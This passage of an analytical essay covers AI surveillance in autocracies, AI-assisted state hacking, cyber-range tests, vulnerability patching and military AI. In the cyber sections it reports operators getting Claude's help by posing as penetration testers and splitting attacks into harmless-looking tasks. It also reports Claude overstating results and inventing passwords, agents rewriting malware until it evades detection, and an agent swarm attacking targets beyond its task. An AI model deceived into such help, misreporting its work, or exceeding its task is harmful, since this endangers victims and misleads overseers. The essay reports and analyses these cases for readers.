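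Deal counts are limited evidence because the economists knew the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals, and an announcement does not prove that a system worked or that anyone used it for repression. One of the German deals supplied security equipment for a bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

The table also shows that Chinese companies made only about a quarter of the deals with weak democracies and autocracies, and American companies about a tenth. Companies from other countries made nearly two thirds, so most of the trade could continue even if China and the United States both stopped selling.

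More recent evidence suggests that China still leads. *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a summary of ASPI's December study that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz, 2026) collects more than 200 policing and security agreements that China's Ministry of Public Security has made since 2006. According to the Carnegie Endowment, which published the paper, 170 of these are bilateral agreements with a total of 61 countries. The agreements give foreign police forces regular contact with officers who already use the technology, although they are not themselves sales.

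Western companies now supply tools for repression through user accounts, which a count of export deals would not include. The consultant who built Mali's phone-monitoring platform needed only a Claude account, with no announced contract or shipment of equipment.

### How AI could mislead a ruler

Some political scientists argue that AI could leave autocrats worse informed, because frightened people hide their views and so make the state's data about them false. Suppose that 40 per cent of a city's people are unhappy with the government, but only one in ten of them ever says so online. A model that classified every post correctly would identify only 4 per cent of the city's people as unhappy. A system that the police trained on those posts would learn to recognise outspoken people and would class the silent 36 per cent as loyal. Surveys suggest that such self-censorship varies widely among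 autocracies and is unusually common in China.

Officials distort the data too. *Juking the Stats*, an article on Chinese statistics, explains that central governments use figures to judge lower officials because closer supervision is expensive, which gives those officials a reason to falsify the numbers. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) expect the same with AI. Local officials may suppress alerts when their leaders want to hear that all is calm, and inflate them when the leaders want vigilance. The companies that sell the systems have a motive to exaggerate how well they work.

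Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can create a feedback loop that confirms what a ruler already believes. If he distrusts a region, for example, he may send more cameras and police there. They will record more offences, and a system trained on those records will rate the region as even more dangerous.

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's COVID-19 health code. It gave each person a green, yellow or red status, which determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, protests against the lockdowns broke out across the country, and on December 7 the government lifted most of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this swing from strict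 control to sudden retreat "threshold whiplash".

The example is only partly convincing. The health code was a tool for enforcing quarantine, not for predicting dissent. The authorities also tracked down some of the protesters afterwards, and the Communist Party stayed in power. Still, one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems did not prevent the protests or warn the leadership in time to avoid them.

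An autocrat might avoid the problem by using data that people don't produce for the state to see. Someone who praises the leader in public may still search for banned news or visit a known activist, and a year of movements and purchases is harder to fake than a post. Yang and Roberts, in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that data from democracies are also valuable to AI that autocracies use for repression. A model trained on open criticism of governments may detect the same opinions when someone else only hints at them.

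These methods would help, but less over time. People are candid in private data only while they believe it is private, and users who learn that the police read their chats will be as careful there as they are in public. The police would also struggle to check the model's guesses about silent people, because they would need to know what those people really think, and people may say whatever will end an interrogation.

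More accurate AI could reduce false alarms to a number an autocrat could easily tolerate. If a system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 instead of one in 100, false alarms in a city of 10 million would fall from about 100,000 to about 1,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they argue that no improvement in AI can remove the problem because dissidents are so rare that most of the people flagged will be innocent.

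The data problem hardly affects face recognition of a known suspect, which Anastasopoulos and Lian agree AI does well. It matters more for judging a country's mood, and most for predicting an uprising. People often join a protest only when they see that many others have joined, so they may not know beforehand what they will do, and no amount of private data can reveal a decision they have not yet made.

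### What China's security agencies want from AI

Chinese police have long collected more data than they could use. netaskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters* describes a programme from 2017 that was meant to bring together the notoriously fragmented records of provincial police bureaus. The fragmentation has persisted. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study from November by Rinaldi and Mei (2026), examines how Chinese security agencies understand intelligentization, the government's term for building AI into military or police work. It found that Xi Jinping had centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy that carries it out. AI platforms are supposed to show the central government more of what happens at lower levels, so Rinaldi and Mei call intelligentization "a workaround, not a restructuring".

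They warn that a policy meant to remove old vulnerabilities may create new ones. One may come from the data problem, because leaders in Beijing who watch the country through a platform still depend on what local bureaus enter into it, and they may trust a risk score more than they would trust the official who supplied the data. The officials who misused the health code in Henan were local. A platform that joins many agencies' records would also be a more valuable target for foreign spies.

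The Chinese government also worries about its citizens using AI. More than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) reports that in September the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, warned that AI could mass-produce persuasive writing that seems human, and that this could threaten the Party's hold on power. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (The News International, 2026) attributes a similar warning to the minister, Chen Yixin. A security ministry gains influence by describing threats, so the warning is weak evidence that the danger is great. It does suggest that Chinese security officials don't think AI guarantees that the Party will stay in power.

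### Stronger autocracy and permanent autocracy

Some people fear that AI could make autocracy permanent. That is a much larger claim than that AI makes autocracy stronger, and simple arithmetic shows how much larger. Suppose a regime has the same chance of falling every year:

| Chance of falling each year | Average time until it falls | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 years | 1.7% |
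| 3% | 33 years | 4.8% |
| 2% | 50 years | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

If AI cut a dictatorship's yearly risk of falling by a quarter, from 4 to 3 per cent, the regime would last eight years longer on average, which is far from permanent. To give it a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, AI would have to remove more than 97 per cent of the risk. Even a quarter is generous, because *AI-tocracy* measured a reduction in the effect of weather on local unrest, and most of that unrest never threatened the government.

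Regimes also fall for reasons that have little to do with crowds, such as coups, succession fights, lost wars and ruined economies. Face recognition is little use against generals plotting a coup, because the ruler already knows who they are. Reading their messages might be more useful, but no one has measured how much this reduces the risk of a coup.

A regime can also survive when its surveillance fails. Iran's cameras did not stop women from defying the hijab rules or prevent mass protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

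Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle that could entrench autocracy, in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve the AI. They add that this cycle is not inevitable, because the state might still frighten off or rob its own inventors. Seven years of data are also too few to show how long it would last.

The case that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent depends mostly on powerful AI, which could replace the people who are able to disobey. *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a 2025 report from the National Endowment for Democracy, finds that authoritarian leaders and their security services still make most security decisions themselves, although algorithms increasingly suggest what to do. If machines took over both that work and the work of soldiers, few people would be left to carry out a coup. The ruler could still lose a war, so to be safe from every threat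 he would also need power over other states.

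## State cyber operations with AI

Governments already exert power inside other countries by breaking into their computers. Much of this is espionage, in which the intruder copies information and hopes the victim never notices. A government may also gain hidden access to a system such as a power grid so that it could sabotage it in a later crisis. In war, it may disrupt an enemy's systems, for instance to cut off communications while its troops advance.

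In 2024 agencies from the United States and several allies warned that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Its targets, which included water and energy companies, made little sense for spying, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing for sabotage. On February 24, 2022, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries.

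Democracies also carry out cyber operations. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, a program that wrecked about 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran, to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the United States and Britain were spying on a huge scale, including on allies. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, a claim President Trump denied. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the American National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

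Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has attributed three quarters of the attacks on the country's critical infrastructure over a year to hostile states, including Russia, China and Iran, according to Computer Weekly. The NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure between January and May 2026. A country that finds an intruder often can't tell the intruder's purpose, because access that lets someone copy files may also let them delete them.

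### Which parts of an operation AI speeds up

Hackers break in through a weakness, such as a programming mistake, a stolen password or an employee who opens the wrong link. Large programs contain millions of lines of code, too many for a small team to check. A language model can search all of them for likely mistakes and test each one on a copy of the program. Hackers can also use a model to write messages to employees in their own language, or to adapt one method to hundreds of organisations.

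After state hackers break into a system, they have to work out what they have found. Hackers who stole hundreds of gigabytes of Ukrainian email used to need people who could read Ukrainian. An AI model can now translate and sort the email, much as Claude did for the Chinese office that profiled religious leaders.

People still choose the targets and decide when an operation is worth the risk of discovery. They also need servers and accounts that investigators can't easily trace to a government. Success still depends partly on luck, since the target may have recently fixed the weakness, or the only employee with the right password may be away.

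Sabotage depends on people and equipment more than espionage does. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges of the type Iran used. A model might have written the program faster, but the makers would still have needed the centrifuges. The Russian hackers who cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks. Engineers restored the supply within hours by operating switches by hand. The NCSC considers it almost certain that AI will keep improving "elements" of such operations, but finding weaknesses faster doesn't remove the delays elsewhere.

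### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known state operation to use AI. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run programs as well as write them, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be one target in six if it means about five.

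The group built a system in which Claude broke the operation into small technical tasks and gave them to other copies of itself. Each task looked ordinary on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing clients' defences. They relied overwhelmingly on hacking tools that anyone can download, and the software they built themselves mostly connected those tools to Claude.

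In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. Claude spent two to six hours stealing and sorting a database, and a person contributed five to twenty minutes. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimates from the volume and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work across the whole campaign, but it did not publish the calculation. The estimate describes how the work was divided and does not show how much less skill the group needed.

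Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, for example claiming to have passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Spies can tolerate such errors because they mostly waste time, but in an attack on a power grid at the start of a war, one bad password could ruin the timing or alert the defenders.

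Security researchers criticised the evidence because Anthropic named no victims, gave no grounds for blaming China, and left out technical indicators, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, which other companies could have looked for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher among the critics, thought existing defences would probably catch the freely available tools anyway. Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which had put the peak at thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands in total, often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

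Outsiders therefore have to rely on Anthropic's account of who ran the campaign and how many intrusions succeeded. In September 2026 Anthropic used a more cautious phrase, "suspected state-sponsored". The claim that a model can do most of the work in such a campaign is better supported, by later cases and independent tests.

### State-linked cases in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage operation against Ukraine and its supporters. The company's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. They copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. They also stole the software kit for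 a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. To reach travelling officials and drone makers, they broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

Security companies usually make spying harder by learning to recognise an intruder's tools, which forces the intruder to build new ones. The Russian group used AI agents, meaning models that carry out a series of actions on their own, to check whether security products had recognised its tools and, if so, to rewrite the tools until they were no longer detected. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around such defences faster than defenders can update them. The evidence for this case is better than for the 2025 campaign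 because Anthropic published technical indicators and Microsoft had already described the hotel method in July.

It is less clear whether a state was behind a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates. The group's AI agents searched security software and network equipment for unknown weaknesses, even while the operators were away, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible weaknesses in a month. The group also collected foreign military publications that would interest the Chinese state. Yet Anthropic reports that the group's hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China, which is hard to reconcile with the citizen records the group took from a Southeast Asian government agency. The operators could have been students building a reputation, or contractors like those China's security services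 are known to buy from.

Investigators used to treat an attacker's skill as a clue to their identity, but AI has made that clue unreliable. A lone French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties and media for a month, entirely through access stolen from other customers. A government that wants to retaliate for an attack now has less evidence about whom to blame.

Other companies have found similar activity. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using language models for research, translation and simple programming, and had gained little new ability from them. In November 2025 Google's threat intelligence team described malware that Russian military hackers had used in Ukraine. While running, the malware prompted the Chinese open-weight model Qwen for commands.

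These reports contain almost nothing about democracies because AI companies look for misuse. An American or allied intelligence agency using a model under contract would be an authorised customer, so its operations would not appear in them.

### How capability rose during 2026

The hackers in Anthropic's September report, like the surveillance operators, used the company's less capable models. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had been available to selected partners since April 2026 through Project Glasswing. This limited release was meant to let the partners fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

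The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company, and an attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

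AISI also measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task that leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Over a year, that is growth by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9.

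The institute had previously estimated a doubling every 8 months, or a factor of 2.8 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the newer, faster trend.

AISI next spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with many of the defences that experts recommend and no planted way in. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to take control of the research part of the network. The results below come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

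| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is a small sample, but if its true success rate were below 78 per cent, the chance of that result would have been less than 5 per cent.

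Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards were off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions. Automatic protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms. The machines lacked the latest updates and one important Windows defence. A mistake in the network's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services or real users, though these differences did not always help the models.

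Many real networks are poorly defended too. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that US government testers broke deep into two infrastructure organisations. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly evidence for the second ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more relevant to the first because it used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on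 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top category, "Elite".

More capable agents may also attack targets that nobody chose. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a large extrapolation from one incident that did minimal damage. However, states have lost control of simpler software. In 2017 Russia released the destructive program NotPetya against Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world, including Russian ones.

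### From finding a weakness to repairing it

Suppose a million machines run a program with the same flaw. If an attacker finds the flaw first, all of them are vulnerable until the maker also finds it and releases a patch. If the maker finds it first, much of the danger comes after the release, because attackers can study the patch to learn what the flaw was and attack machines that haven't installed the patch yet.

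Say that 10 per cent of the machines never get the repair, and that each week half of the other machines still waiting install it. After t days, the share still exposed is

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^(t/7).

If AI cuts the time attackers need to turn the repair into an attack from three weeks to one day, the share of machines they find exposed rises from 21 to 92 per cent. Owners can respond by updating faster. If half of the waiting machines installed the repair each day instead of each week, the share exposed after one day would fall to 55 per cent.

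Faster updating cannot bring the figure below 10 per cent, because some machines cannot be updated. The maker of a hospital scanner may have gone out of business, or a water company may be unable to switch off a pump controller to update it. Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* on newly discovered flaws in internet-connected devices, many of which are hard to update. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

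Firefox, the web browser, provides some of the best evidence that AI can help defenders. With access to Mythos Preview, its makers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026). If developers remove old flaws faster than they add new ones, attackers will eventually have less to find. But Anthropic makes the model, and a count of fixes does not show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. Firefox is also easier to patch than most software, since one organisation controls the code and most copies update themselves.

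The maintainers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month, Horne said in a speech covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. As of early November, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It explained that the attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some of the rise may come from existing attackers switching to AI. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so many victims could have protected themselves with ordinary fixes and precautions.

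Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chismon based this view on security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one. An attacker can let an agent act freely and accept that it will sometimes crash a server. A hospital can't give an agent the same freedom over its own machines, and a manager has to approve the risk. The British government is trying out frontier models for its own defence and describes this work in *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

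### Weaknesses in cryptography

Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, can take years to repair because the same methods are built into phones, bank cards and satellites, so it is best to find them before a method is in use. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For a key with 128 bits of strength, that would reduce the attacker's work from about 2^128 steps to 2^64. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. It had not been deployed, so no systems needed repair.

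Later findings seem more sensitive. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

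Secrecy gives engineers time to replace a weak method, but it could also give the NSA, which both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, time to exploit it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month that researchers should disclose such discoveries carefully but not slow their work, because no one can assume that the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

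### First access and the entente argument

Cyber operations provide some of the most concrete arguments for the entente strategy. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Instead, American companies and their partners had the first chance to repair their software.

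Suppose that, in the earlier example, defenders with the new model need 20 days to find the flaw and 10 days to prepare a repair. With a lead of 30 days, they would release the repair just as the rival got a similar model, and all one million machines would still be exposed. With a lead of 90 days, owners would have 60 days to install the repair, which would leave 10.2 per cent of machines exposed. Another year would protect only a further 0.2 per cent. For any one flaw, a lead of a few months provides nearly all the benefit. A coalition would need to keep its lead only because each new model finds flaws that the previous one missed.

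Open-weight models shorten the head start of whoever gets a new capability first, because anyone, including criminals and small states, can use them and remove their safeguards. In 2025 AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability. It has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that open-weight models may not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. The theft of a frontier model could also end a lead in a day. Anthropic reports that a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. None of the attempts to reach the model worked, but a foreign intelligence service would have more money and patience.

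The United States has lost control of a cyber weapon before. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for about five years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, North Korea used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Hundreds of thousands of machines still did not have the patch. In June, Russia used the tool in NotPetya, which the White House estimated caused $10 billion in damage.

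That history points to a conflict within the entente strategy. A coalition can use first access to protect its members or to spy on its rivals, but often it can't do both with the same flaw. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it also protects any foreign ministry that runs Windows, but a government that keeps the flaw secret leaves its own hospitals exposed. American agencies have a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose. A model that found thousands of flaws would make it riskier to keep any of them secret, since a rival with a similar model would probably find many of the same ones.

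Rivals can't see which choice the coalition has made. After the release of Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side set up a Gatling gun. Anthropic treats the remark as a sign of how far ahead American AI is. A Chinese official might take it as a reason to build a similar model quickly, especially if he feared the United States would use such a model against China's nuclear command or AI projects.

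## How a lead in AI could become military dominance

A country can do great damage by breaking into a rival's computers, but hacking alone seldom wins a war. For a lead in AI to become the "robust military superiority" of the entente proposal, several things have to happen one after another:

1. One side builds a better model.
2. The model gives that side better plans, better weapons or faster weapons research.
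3. Factories produce the new weapons in large numbers.
4. Commanders and soldiers learn to fight with them.
5. The other side fails to find an answer in time.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines 50 million geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and asks whether they could dominate it through superior weapons, cyber operations, influence operations or manufacturing. Intelligence contributes most to the early steps toward military dominance, while the later steps depend more on factories, training and what the enemy does.

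### What a lead of one or two years amounts to

Anthropic argued in *2028* that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Converting that lead into a difference in ability requires a measure that grows at a steady rate. The best known is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Like AISI's measure of cyber ability, it defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

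The latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. At that rate:

- a lead of 12 months is 12 ÷ 4 = 3 doublings, or 2³ = 8 times;
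- a lead of 24 months is 24 ÷ 4 = 6 doublings, or 2⁶ = 64 times.

If the follower's best model could succeed at eight-hour tasks half the time, the best model of a leader one year ahead could succeed at 64-hour tasks just as often. With a two-year lead, it could do the same for 512-hour tasks, each about three months of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from January, gave different estimates for different starting years:

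| Models released since | Doubling time | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 13 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 48 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 300 times |

The time horizon trend seems fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons of individual models were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

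A time horizon describes how hard a task a model can manage, so none of these figures is a ratio of military power. A model with a horizon 64 times longer does not work 64 times faster or make an army 64 times stronger. Often the longer horizon gives no advantage. If an analyst needs ten minutes to find a tank in a satellite image, both sides' models can already do the job, and the leader gains nothing there from a model that can do three months of work.

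The tasks are also unlike war. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they have clear instructions, and a computer can score most of the results. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. The gap between benchmarks and real work may be large even at OpenAI and Google, whose engineers have no enemy trying to mislead them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how the two companies use AI in their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

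### Planning and command

A modern army depends on staff officers who read reports, pick out targets, assign aircraft or guns to them, and write orders. AI could let a small staff do this faster than an enemy can move.

The United States already has some evidence that AI can reduce the number of people needed for targeting. Its military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors. In a 2024 study for CSET, Emelia Probasco reported that an American army corps using Maven in exercises had about 20 people doing targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. The corps achieved this largely without language models, by practising for several years with engineers at hand, which suggests that the organisation mattered at least as much as the quality of the AI. The exercises could not show how well the system would work while a capable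 enemy was attacking its satellites and networks.

The American military has since moved quickly to adopt language models. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it unveiled GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees, as an article in Foreign Affairs notes. A January 2026 strategy set a goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

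According to Anthropic, China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has procured DeepSeek's language models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek, while only one had mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours.

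Reuters could not establish how much of this was in use. The system assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, or more than 200 a second, so it was probably making quick calculations with little of the reasoning a staff officer would do. The procurement records are better evidence of how widely the PLA is looking for AI. CSET researchers examined 2,857 of its AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that many went to private firms and universities, as well as to the traditional state arms makers.

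Anthropic claims that a government with a new AI capability could deploy it "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for software that runs on computers an army already owns, and the American 30-day goal is consistent with that. It is much less plausible for anything that needs new hardware.

It is also unclear how much better the plans would be. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI is valuable to planners because it can map millions of possible paths through a conflict, and that it should not be judged on whether it predicts which one will happen. But someone still has to decide which paths deserve attention, and models are weakest at this kind of judgement. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. As with those evaluations, no computer can mark a war plan right or wrong before it is used.

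### How autonomous drones are in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence about AI in weapons. Human pilots still steer most of the small attack drones there by video. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. Developers have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way.

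Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, 1,000 drones would score about 750 hits instead of 150, and an army without the software would need five times as many drones to get the same result. The estimate draws on the experience of people who build and use the drones, so it may be too high, but even half the improvement would be important.

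The software runs on a small, cheap chip inside the drone and is far simpler than a frontier model. Both sides have it. This counts against the idea that the country with the best models will have the best weapons, since the most useful military AI so far has been simple enough for everyone to copy.

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide the work among themselves. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used swarm software from a local company, Swarmer, more than a hundred times. A typical mission used one scouting drone and two that carried bombs. The largest used eight drones, and the company had tested a swarm of 25. People chose the target and gave permission to attack, and the drones worked out when each would strike. A mission took three people instead of nine.

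The swarms of 2025 saved labour, but they were small and did not choose whom to kill. Amodei fears swarms of millions of drones. To field one, an army would need better software, but also batteries, radio links that survive jamming, and the drones themselves.

The other side would adapt in the meantime. When jamming became widespread in Ukraine, both armies began to use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which no one can jam. The cable did much of what the new guidance software was meant to do, without any AI. Soldiers have also hung nets over roads to stop drones.

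### Research and production

More capable AI might design weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Its effect on the speed of research depends on how much of the work takes place at a desk. Suppose that a new missile takes ten years, with four years of design and paperwork and six years of building and testing. Suppose also, generously, that a model with an 8 times longer time horizon makes the desk work 8 times faster:

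- 8 times faster: 4 ÷ 8 + 6 = 6.5 years
- 64 times faster: 4 ÷ 64 + 6 ≈ 6.1 years

The eightfold improvement saves three and a half years, and increasing it to 64-fold saves only another five months. AI could also shorten the other six years, for instance by simulating some of the tests, but engineers would still have to fire real missiles to check the simulations.

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is both more optimistic about what AI could do and more worried. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. His evidence comes from the accounts of two satellite-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration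 and sales make up another 21 to 22 per cent, most of it for mental work.

His figures do not quite support a tenfold saving. If research and administration became free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of what they spend now, on materials, parts, welding, assembly, launches and some engineering. For costs to fall tenfold, AI would also have to remove roughly 70 to 80 per cent of that. Pimpale replies that parts contain hidden mental work too. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. That argument is stronger for specialised parts that companies make in small numbers than for steel, explosives and fuel.

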